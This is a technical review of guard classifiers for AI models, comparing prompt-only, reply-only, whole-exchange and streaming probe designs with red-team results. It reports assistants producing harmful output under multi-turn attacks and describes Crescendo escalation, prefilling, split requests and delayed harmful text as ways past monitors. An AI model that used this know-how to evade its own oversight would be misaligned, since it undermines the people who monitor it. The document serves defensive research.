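In some of these tasks, the user's messages don't contain all the harmful instructions. The attacker may have put the rest in a log or configuration file that the agent reads while it works, so a guard could read every user message and still miss them. Anthropic's classifier for actions in Claude Code partly avoids this problem by reading the agent's tool calls along with the user's messages.

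### What earlier user messages cannot supply

Many messages make sense without the assistant's replies. Huang and colleagues used a language model to sort messages from real conversations and found that 36.4% of those sent partway through were largely self-contained. Others needed only the user's earlier messages. For example, one user asked for a storage design and then sent corrections detailed enough for the assistant to start over. But when another user asked for references and later wrote, "The second one is not working," a reader would need the assistant's list to know which reference the user meant.

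The message "Say more about the second" in the alarm conversation has the same problem. The next table shows what the user's earlier messages can and can't add in that conversation.

| What the guard needs to know | Do the user's earlier messages show it? |
|---|---|
| The user said at the start that they install alarms | Yes, though it may not be true |
| The user asked for a break-in plan one piece at a time | Often, if the pieces are recognisable together |
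| Which alarm "the second" refers to | No, unless the user also named it |
| The web page explains how to defeat that alarm | No |
| The assistant's next answer will include a way to defeat it | No, because the answer doesn't exist yet |

Attackers can exploit the gaps in the lower rows. Sheta and colleagues also tested Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and narrows them until the assistant produces something harmful. In 149 successful attacks, the user's messages looked no more suspicious than ordinary WildChat messages when scored one at a time, with an AUROC of 0.50. When the messages were joined together, they looked less suspicious than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.32. Llama Guard 3 did worse on the user's messages, scoring 0.14 one at a time and 0.19 joined, although its developers also designed it to read the assistant's replies.

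Sheta and colleagues found that in the successful attacks, the users' wording usually stayed neutral and formal, and the harmful material appeared in the assistant's replies. Reading more of the user's messages can't reveal that material, but a guard that also reads the replies might catch it.

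## Reading a reply together with the request

A harmful request does not always lead to a harmful reply, because the assistant may refuse or give a harmless answer. Mishra and colleagues measured how often a request and its reply differ in harmfulness. They sent about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and kept 41,944 prompt-reply pairs. Each prompt had a "benign" or "malicious" label from its source dataset. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then labelled a reply harmful if it complied with a malicious intent.

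The prompt and reply labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.505 − 0.472) / (1 − 0.472) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The figure is low because the source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were harmful. The labels could therefore have agreed on at most about 51% of pairs, even if every harmful reply had followed a malicious prompt. The published totals imply that about 97% of harmful replies did, so nearly all the disagreement comes from malicious prompts that received a safe reply. In this corpus, a guard that blocked every malicious prompt would have stopped almost all the harmful replies, but it would also have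 blocked about 14 safe exchanges for each harmful one.

"Malicious" also has two meanings in the corpus. In AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, a malicious prompt asks for something harmful. In the other two datasets with malicious prompts, it is an injection, which tries to override the assistant's instructions but may not ask for anything dangerous. AdvBench supplied only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts, so about 84% of these labels refer to injection. The 50.46% is therefore a poor guide to how often models answer requests for harmful information.

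The reply labels are more reliable. Two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs, and the judge agreed with one of them on 95.4% and with the other on 92.6%. The two people agreed with each other on 92.6%.

Whether a prompt got a harmful reply also depended on which model answered it. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 got a harmful reply from at least one model, 159 from exactly one and only 18 from all seven. The other 491 of those 509 got harmful replies from some models and safe replies from others, and a guard that reads only the prompt cannot tell these replies apart.

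### How much the reply improves detection

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with their full replies, then tested each one on 6,998 pairs, with and without the reply. The table gives AUPRC, for which random guessing would score about 0.036.

| Classifier | Original, prompt only | Original, prompt and reply | Fine-tuned, prompt only | Fine-tuned, prompt and reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
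| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |

Before fine-tuning, the reply helped mainly Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, whose developers designed them to read replies. After fine-tuning, it helped all five models. Llama Guard 3's score rose from 0.052 to 0.885, and the others gained between 0.19 and 0.31.

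Reading the reply mostly reduced false alarms. The fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 caught 88% of the harmful pairs with the reply and 85% without it. But the share of its flags that were correct fell from 75% to 7% without the reply, because it also flagged about two-fifths of the safe pairs.

The jump from 0.052 to 0.885 overstates how much the reply adds. All five classifiers were trained on the same prompts with replies, and Llama Guard 3 apparently came to rely on the reply so heavily that it was almost useless without one. The other four scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone, so the prompt does contain useful evidence. A more cautious comparison is between the best score from the prompt alone, LAYA's 0.510, and the best score from the prompt and reply together, 0.885.

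Even that gap may be an overestimate, because Mishra and colleagues did not train any classifier on prompts alone, and they acknowledge that one might do better. Karne's results with retrained guards suggest that the right training can make a large difference.

Some test sets make a prompt-only classifier look better than it is. If one dataset supplies most of the harmful exchanges, a classifier can score well by recognising that dataset's style of prompt. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) controlled for this by keeping only prompts that had both safe and unsafe replies. Predictions from the prompt alone then fell to near chance, even where they had been strong on the full dataset. A simple classifier that read only the reply still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.84 on the two datasets with human labels.

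Some of the signal in those replies came from style. Twelve surface features alone, including length, punctuation and lists, gave an AUROC of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.64 on the other. A guard that relies on such features may do worse when the assistant's writing style changes, for example after a model update.

### What a perfect verdict on the request would miss

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) provides the data to work out how well a classifier that judged every request correctly would predict harmful replies. Trained annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts about hate, sex, violence and self-harm. The researchers sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off, and annotators rated the prompt and the reply separately, from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity).

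Among the harmful prompts, 89.3% received a reply with a lower rating than the prompt. Flagging every harmful prompt would have caught 109 of the 141 harmful replies, a recall of 77.3%. Precision would have been only 12.8%, because about 740 of the flagged prompts received safe replies.

The alarm would have missed 32 harmful replies to prompts that the annotators rated safe. Of these, 29 had the lowest harmful rating and 3 had the middle one. All seven replies with the highest rating followed harmful prompts, so a check on the request alone would have caught them, but it would also have raised many false alarms. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level of severity, so the check's precision would differ in ordinary traffic.

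Only about 3% of harmful replies in Mishra and colleagues' corpus followed benign prompts, compared with 23% in Hu and colleagues' corpus. Different definitions of a harmful reply explain at least part of the gap. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if it complied with a malicious intent, which nearly rules out harmful replies to benign prompts. Hu and colleagues had annotators rate the reply separately, so a reply that added unrequested violent detail could count as harmful.

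Replies are also harder to judge than requests. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a scoring guide and compared its ratings with the human ratings in each category of harm.

| Text that GPT-5 rated | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 92% | 82% |
| Replies | 48% | 23% |

Harmful replies were much rarer than harmful prompts, which explains some of the drop in precision but not the drop in recall. Nearly half of GPT-5's errors on replies involved educational or explanatory text, and most of the rest involved alarming words in a harmless context. A guard that reads replies has more evidence, but it also has to distinguish explaining a danger from helping to cause it.

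### Checking the request and the reply separately

A system can check both sides of an exchange without showing them to the same classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which worked this way. An input classifier read the request, and an output-only classifier read the reply while the assistant was writing it, without seeing the request. Either could block the exchange.

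Using the input and output-only classifiers together stopped more attacks than using the input classifier alone. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a sample of queries from people Anthropic paid to attack a prototype. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against an assistant with only its own safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output-only classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The prototype was far too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals there by 0.38 percentage points.

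One clear advantage of an output-only classifier is that a user can influence it only through what the assistant writes. A false claim in the request, such as "I install alarms for a living", never reaches the classifier. The next table uses the alarm conversation to compare this design with the alternatives.

| Classifier | What it reads | A harmful exchange it could miss | A safe exchange it could flag |
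|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The request | An installer asks for an installation plan, and the reply explains how to defeat the alarm | The user asks for a break-in plan, and the assistant would have refused |
| Output-only | The reply | The user asks which alarm is easiest to defeat, and the reply is only "the second one" | An installer asks about weaknesses to fix, and the reply lists them |
| Exchange | Both | A burglar claims to be an installer and gets a list of weaknesses | The user asks for a break-in plan, and the assistant refuses |

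Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit two gaps between Anthropic's separate classifiers. A request can consist of parts that look harmless separately, so that an input classifier fails to recognise their combined meaning. A reply can also depend on the request for its meaning. Such replies are common in ordinary conversation, like "the second one" in the table, but an attacker can create the dependence on purpose.

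Sharma and colleagues anticipated that some replies would be impossible to understand without the request, so they trained their input classifier to block requests for such replies. This approach relies on the input classifier recognising those requests, because the output classifier receives only the reply and cannot recover the missing meaning.

Attacks of this kind can make the assistant less capable, which limits the damage. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that an attacker could find a method that preserves even more of the assistant's accuracy.

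### One classifier for the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It judges the request first, as an input classifier would, and then keeps judging as the reply arrives, with the request still in its input. The classifier can therefore read an answer that combines the parts of a divided request, or the earlier message that gave a word in the answer a special meaning.

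Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it unchanged. Using it to read the replies took extra compute because it was larger than the old output-only classifier.

To compare the systems, they invited people to look for a single attack method that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

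| | Input and output-only classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model that judged replies | A smaller internal model | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Assistant under protection | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
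| Refusals in production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

Anthropic says successful attacks fell by more than half. It says the old system was weak partly because it judged requests and replies separately, even when attackers had linked them.

### How far the red-team result can be trusted

The comparison rests on very few vulnerabilities. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about 4 (226 × 0.0187 ≈ 4.2), and the red team found 2. If the systems were equally secure and each of the 15 vulnerabilities was equally likely to turn up at any query, the exchange classifier would have had 2 or fewer about a quarter of the time. The difference is in the expected direction, but chance could easily have produced it.

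Later tests add some support. Cunningham and colleagues built two more systems that judged whole exchanges and used less compute. Red teams found 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to one and 1 in 198,000 queries to the other. Across all three exchange-based systems, they found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. But the later systems also had newer classifiers, and the researchers changed the rewards and four of the eight questions, so the later tests do not isolate the effect of reading both sides.

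The original comparison has the same difficulty. Haiku 3.5 replaced a smaller model for classifying replies, and a larger model might have caught more attacks even without seeing the request. To separate the effect of model size from the effect of seeing the request, Anthropic would have to run Haiku 3.5 both as an output-only classifier and as an exchange classifier under the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues do not report such a test.

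The assistants differed too. Cunningham and colleagues doubt this matters much, because earlier work found that the whole system's strength depended largely on its classifiers. That is plausible, though a more capable assistant could give attackers more useful answers, which would make its classifier look worse. In that case the exchange classifier's advantage would be larger than it appears in the table.

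The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort, because one person may send thousands of similar queries while another tries a few careful ideas. The researchers counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were not really attacking the system. This is sensible, but it means that the classifier being tested partly determines how many queries count. Measuring effort by time also favours the exchange classifier. The attackers estimated that the one method that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four that worked against the old system.

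The refusal rates make it less likely that the exchange classifier stopped more attacks simply by blocking more of everything. It refused about 38 of every 100,000 production queries, while the old pair refused about 73. The researchers had set both systems to refuse the same share of WildChat conversations. The production figures come from the first week after each launch, so the traffic differed, and some of the refusals were presumably correct.

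There is good reason to expect an exchange classifier to close both gaps, and the red-team results are consistent with that. But those results are too few, and too confounded by other changes, to show how much of the improvement came from the classifier's wider input.

### When the request distorts the verdict on the reply

Showing a guard the request creates a new kind of error, in which the guard marks a safe reply as unsafe because the user's request was unsafe. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested for this with 250 safe replies. They paired each reply with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, and had guards classify the reply. Since the reply was the same in both cases, the verdict should not have changed.

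Changing the prompt made many guards return "unsafe" verdicts more often. The share of these verdicts rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian did better, with increases of 13 and 14 points.

This error affects the exchanges that a guard on replies is supposed to let through. In Mishra and colleagues' corpus, at least 93% of replies to malicious prompts were safe. If a guard flags many of those replies because of the prompt, it loses much of its advantage over a guard that blocks the prompt. The effect may be larger or smaller in real use, since at least one of the two pairings in each of Lek and colleagues' tests was artificial. A genuine refusal fits the harmful request it answers and may be easier for a guard to recognise.

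Two guards had almost no such error. The increase was 0.4 points for NVIDIA's NemoGuard and zero for Google's ShieldGemma, both of which use separate prompt templates for requests and replies. ShieldGemma's result means less, because at its normal threshold it misses many harmful replies, and a guard that rarely flags anything will rarely change its verdict. NemoGuard did well on ordinary tests of replies, so a guard can read the request without the request biasing its verdict on the reply.

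Lek and colleagues also built a guard, LLaDA-Guard, that scores the words of the reply instead of producing a verdict directly. It estimates how probable the reply would be if the correct label were "unsafe" and how probable it would be if the label were "safe", and takes the difference:

s = log p(reply | request, unsafe) − log p(reply | request, safe)

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the reply better. Both terms include the request as context, but the guard estimates probabilities only for the reply. In the test with matched prompts, LLaDA-Guard's "unsafe" verdicts rose by 6 points. When the same model predicted the label directly, its AUPRC fell from 0.929 to 0.910 on one set of replies and from 0.981 to 0.941 on another.

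The reply can also mislead a guard. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusals in two widely used training datasets almost always carry a "harmless" label, and that some guards have learned to treat refusal wording as a sign that the whole reply is safe. Before deployment, developers can test for both errors by changing either the request or the reply, but not both, and checking that the verdict changes only when the reply's harmfulness does.

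## Scoring a reply while it is being written

Judging replies takes more compute than judging requests. An input classifier reads the request once, before the assistant starts. A classifier that follows the reply has to give a new verdict each time more text arrives, taking the earlier text into account. If it checked a 1,000-token reply after every 100 tokens and started from the top each time, it would process 5,500 tokens. Storing the results for text it has already read, known as caching, reduces this to 1,000, which is often still far more tokens than the request contains. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, warn that monitoring every conversation with a model as capable as the assistant could double the cost.

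A system that judges each reply once, when it is finished, must either hold the text back until then or show it unchecked. An assistant that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 seconds to produce 1,000, so holding back a reply of that length makes the user wait 20 seconds for the first word. If the system shows the text as it arrives, the user may have read all of it before it is judged. *Kelp* (2025), which presents a guard for unfinished replies, criticises earlier guards for both problems.

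### Stopping a reply partway

Streaming classification avoids this choice by scoring the reply while the assistant writes it. As with an exchange classifier, the request stays in the input view. In the version that *FreoStream* (2026) defines, the guard judges every token:

1. The assistant writes the next token.
2. The guard scores that token, using the request and the whole reply so far.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the system stops the reply. Otherwise the assistant continues, and the steps repeat until the reply ends.

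A guard that checks a reply at every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to end a harmless reply. If each check had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the guard would stop about 10% of harmless 1,000-token replies. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a streaming guard still needs a much lower false-alarm rate per check than a guard that checks each reply once.

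Designers reduce the problem by requiring more evidence before stopping a reply. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the assistant continue until the guard has marked k tokens as harmful. A low k catches more harmful replies but also stops more harmless ones. Anthropic's exchange classifier scores tokens in batches. *SentGuard* waits for complete sentences because verdicts on single tokens tend to be unstable when evidence builds up slowly. It checks them while the assistant keeps writing, and the user sees only text that has passed.

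### Training on labels for the whole exchange

Training a streaming classifier is hard because the labels usually cover the whole exchange, while the classifier has to score every partial version of it. Two replies to the alarm installer might open with the same list of tools and steps for fitting a sensor, but then one explains how to defeat the alarm and the other how to test it. The first exchange is labelled "harmful" and the second "harmless", although nothing in the shared opening is harmful. Standard training applies the label at every token, so it pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5.

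One solution is to label individual tokens. Li and colleagues did this for about 29,000 prompt-reply pairs, according to Mishra and colleagues. This takes a lot of labelling, and guards trained on the labels can stop replies too soon. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 replies. Two guards trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to stop the replies before that point. The paper suggests that these guards react to keywords. Stopping a harmful reply early does no damage, but a guard that reacts to keywords will also stop harmless replies that contain them.

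Cunningham and colleagues keep the whole-exchange labels and change the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They use it to train a linear activation probe, which computes a score at each token t:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of the assistant's activations at that token from every layer. Training sets the weights W and the constant b. The score z_t, called a logit, can be any number, and σ converts it to a probability of harm. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%.

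The first change is to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

One odd token then has little effect. If 15 tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 8, the average is about −2.3, well on the harmless side. But averaging can also hide a very short harmful passage. Five tokens at 6 and eleven at −3 average about −0.2, which is still on the harmless side. In use, the probe replaces this average with a running one that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number between tokens.

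The second change is to give each position its own weight in the loss:

loss = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log p when y is 1 and −log(1 − p) when y is 0, so it is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The weights add up to 1, and positions with high logits get most of the total. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

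Suppose a reply has four positions with averaged logits of −4, −3, −2 and 3. The next table gives the weights and the loss at each position for both possible labels.

| Position | Averaged logit | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.007 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.990 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
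| Weighted loss | | | 0.07 | 3.02 |
| Loss with equal weights | | | 2.31 | 0.81 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's scores are good, because they are low for the harmless opening and high at the end, where the harm appears. Equal weights would still give a loss of 2.31, almost all of it from the opening, while the softmax weights reduce the loss to 0.07. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at position 4 is a false alarm that would have ended the reply, and the softmax weights raise the loss from 0.81 to 3.02.

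The probe's loss would not stay low if it scored everything as harmless. For example, if the last logit in the harmful exchange were −2 instead of 3, the weights would spread over the other positions and the loss would be 2.36.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 attacks collected from red-teamers. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. When the probe used all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and using fewer layers raised that figure. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

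### What a probe costs

A probe is cheap because the assistant has already computed the activations in order to write the reply. The probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost for Gemma 3 27B, using 46 layers with 4,096 activations each:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier has to process the text from scratch, which takes about two operations per parameter. For a small classifier with 4 billion parameters, that is

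2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token

or about 21,000 times as many. The exact ratio depends on the two models, but even a probe with ten times as many activations to read would add almost nothing to the cost of the assistant.

Only someone with access to the assistant's activations can run a probe, so a developer who uses a closed model through an API can't add one. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that the company trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

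### Sending suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier

In a cascade, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra compute but does not block the user, so the designer can set a low threshold there.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade of two language models, one about a third the size of the other. The smaller model processed all traffic and passed only about 10% to the larger one, so it accounted for about 77% of the total compute. Their final system replaces the smaller model with a probe that scores every exchange while the assistant writes. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

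The final score for those exchanges combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is −0.25, so the classifier can outweigh a moderately high probe score. Out of 100,000 queries, the system would send about 5,500 to the second stage and refuse about 50, so more than 99% of the queries the probe flags would not be refused.

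Combining the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's also catches more attacks than either does alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on the red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than another text classifier's scores did, so the probe is less likely than that text classifier to miss the same attacks as the Haiku classifier.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a slightly different cascade, in which the probe has two thresholds. The system lets the text through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and passes it to a language model only if the score falls in between. The cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The study covers only requests about cyberattacks and does not examine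 stopping a reply partway, but it suggests that the savings from a cascade do not depend on Anthropic's particular design.

The next table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Compute is relative to the first system, and "high-risk vulnerability" has the same meaning as before.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusals in production traffic |
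|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output-only classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in compute. The probe cascade uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1% of what the assistant itself uses, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system. Cascades account for only part of the saving. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third rows, and a newer, more efficient classifier accounts for a factor of 3.

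The other two columns are less conclusive. The lowest vulnerability rate is based on a single successful attack. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-model cascade that worked on all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a domain), using automated tools and a lot of effort. The probe cascade's refusal rate was somewhat higher than those of the two systems before it, but it was measured in a trial that scored traffic without blocking anything, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

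A cascade also has a weakness that a single large classifier doesn't, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. *Before the Last Token* (2026) found this in a cascade whose probe reads only the activations at the end of the prompt. On two standard sets of harmful requests, the probes caught between 96% and 100%. They also did well on a third set, but they missed a substantial share of the same requests when the researchers wrapped them in jailbreak templates. A streaming probe has more chances to catch an attack because it can still flag one after the assistant starts to answer.

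### How much of the reply a guard needs

Mishra and colleagues measured how early a guard can classify a reply. They took the five classifiers they had fine-tuned on full replies and tested them on the first 10% of each reply, then the first 20%, and so on. With 30% of the reply, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-reply AUPRC. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC rose from about 0.05 with no reply to 0.78 with 30% and 0.885 with the full reply. For four of the five, most of the improvement came in the first 10%.

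This is plausible because an assistant usually shows at the start whether it will comply. A refusal tends to open with "I can't help with that", and a harmful answer often opens by agreeing. *From Judgment to Interference* describes a guard trained specifically for unfinished replies that did even better. Mishra and colleagues report that it needed about 18% of the reply on average to reach a macro-F1 of at least 0.95, a score that combines precision and recall for both harmful and harmless text.

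Activations give a similar result. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe that reads the activations for the first few tokens of a reply. Its AUROC was between 0.968 and 1.000 on seven open models. The researchers also tested it against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the assistant's answer. Stopping the replies the probe flagged cut the attacks' success rate to zero on every model.

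A live system can't use the 30% figure directly as a rule, because a reply's length is unknown until it ends. Mishra and colleagues also scored each prefix separately rather than running the full monitor, which would check the same reply several times and stop at the first alarm. Repeated checks would catch more harmful replies but also stop more harmless ones, and the test didn't measure how many. The classifiers were not trained on unfinished replies and used thresholds chosen for full ones, so training them for early decisions might improve the results.

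### When the harm comes late

An early verdict is useful only if some sign of the harm appears early. Mishra and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the monitor could get the assistant to begin with a harmless introduction, or delay the harmful part until after a checkpoint. A guard that reads only the opening tokens will miss any harm that follows. Reading further may catch it, but by then the user may already have most of the answer.

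Benchmarks can hide this delay. In tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues graded the complete reply for harm but counted the attack as blocked if the classifier raised an alarm at any point. An alarm on the last line would count as a block even if the dangerous steps had already reached the user. They acknowledge that this scoring may understate how often attacks succeed. A better test would grade only the text that reached the user before the alarm.

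Guards also make more mistakes when they judge a reply before it is finished. According to *FreoStream*, they often stop harmless answers on sensitive topics and defend less well against jailbreaks. For example, a reply may explain how burglars defeat an alarm and then give advice on how to prevent this, but a guard that stops the reply at the first suspicious sentence will never read the advice.

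How a probe combines its scores also matters in long texts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on attacks hidden in very long ones, many close to a million tokens. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of the attacks because the harmless material outweighed the harmful request. A probe that used the highest-scoring window of ten tokens missed 3% and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. These tests covered requests, but averaging over a whole reply would similarly dilute the effect of harmful text that appears late. Anthropic's running average largely avoids this because older tokens lose their influence as the reply continues.

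A system has to delay some of the reply to keep harmful text from reaching the user. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the first tokens until the first check, which protects the opening but not what comes later. OpenAI introduced a more flexible method with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in July 2026. When an activation classifier indicates that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text going to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then blocks or resumes the reply. Most users never notice a delay, because the system pauses only when the classifier flags a reply.

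OpenAI also runs a two-stage cascade on all GPT-5.6 conversations. The first stage detects whether the topic is biology or cybersecurity, and the second, a reasoning model, decides whether to block. The company tested it on deliberately difficult examples.

| Domain | Recall on prompts | Recall on replies | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

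Recall was higher on replies than on prompts in both domains, and overall recall was higher still, presumably because the system can flag a conversation from either the prompt or the reply. The results don't include false positive rates, so they don't show how much harmless work the cascade would interrupt.

The UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, including live feedback on the classifiers' labels. OpenAI worked to block the attacks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

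OpenAI has kept this approach for its newer models. The GPT-6 Astra safeguards build on those for GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna use the same set as before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long agent tasks that don't appear to involve security.

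## Using the assistant's earlier answers to detect gradual escalation

A guard can check every reply and still miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Crescendo attacks escalate gradually, with each mild request building on the assistant's last answer. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced the attack in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) and found that it worked on the leading chat systems of the time for nearly every task they tried.

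Assistants produce harmful content much more often when a request is spread over several turns. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, gave three assistants 132 harmful goals, first as single requests and then as conversations of about four steps. Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful content for 10% of the single requests and in 86% of the conversations. The figures were 1% and 42% for Qwen3-4B, and 0% and 14% for GPT-5-mini. Some of the increase occurs because each extra turn gives the assistant another chance to produce harmful content.

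### Requests that point back to the assistant's text

Suppose the alarm conversation runs a little longer than before, and the user never mentions a break-in.

| User's message | Its meaning without the assistant's answers | What the assistant's answers add |
|---|---|---|
| "Say more about the second." | More detail on something | The second alarm in the list, and its general weaknesses |
| "Which of those matter most at night?" | A question about some unnamed things | "Those" are the weaknesses, not the features |
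| "Put that in order." | A request to tidy up some text | The text is about when the alarm is least reliable |
| "Now make me a plan for my neighbour's house." | A plan of some kind, probably to do with alarms | The plan would apply those weaknesses to a particular house |

The user's messages in this conversation could come from someone helping a neighbour with home security. The assistant's answers, read alone, are general information that a consumer magazine might print. A break-in is a plausible interpretation only when a guard reads both together.

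People learned to exploit context this way long before Crescendo. When Dinan and colleagues asked people to get offensive messages past a classifier, the average score with single messages had fallen to 1.6 by the third round, but it was 2.89 when people had a conversation to build on. The messages written within a conversation were also shorter, because people could hint at something offensive instead of stating it.

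Assistants also become less safe as such conversations go on. In one set of tests in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies from GPT-OSS-20B fell from 46% at the eleventh turn to 28% at the last turn sampled. Rising harmfulness in the user's latest messages, as rated by Llama Guard, did not explain the decline. A guard that read only those messages would therefore have had little evidence of it.

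### The same reply after a longer conversation

Earlier turns can also make a harmful reply harder to detect. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied this in Llama 3 8B, a small, older open model, and in a version with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's activations when it starts to write something harmful. In earlier work, circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8%. Automated multi-turn Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the version with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the original model.

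To find out why, the researchers trained an activation probe for each model on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful exchanges, each with one request and one reply. The probe labels every token of the reply as harmless or harmful. Its accuracy on test data was 99.7% for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one. These figures may be too high, because the researchers seem to have split the data by token. If so, some replies had tokens in both the training and test data.

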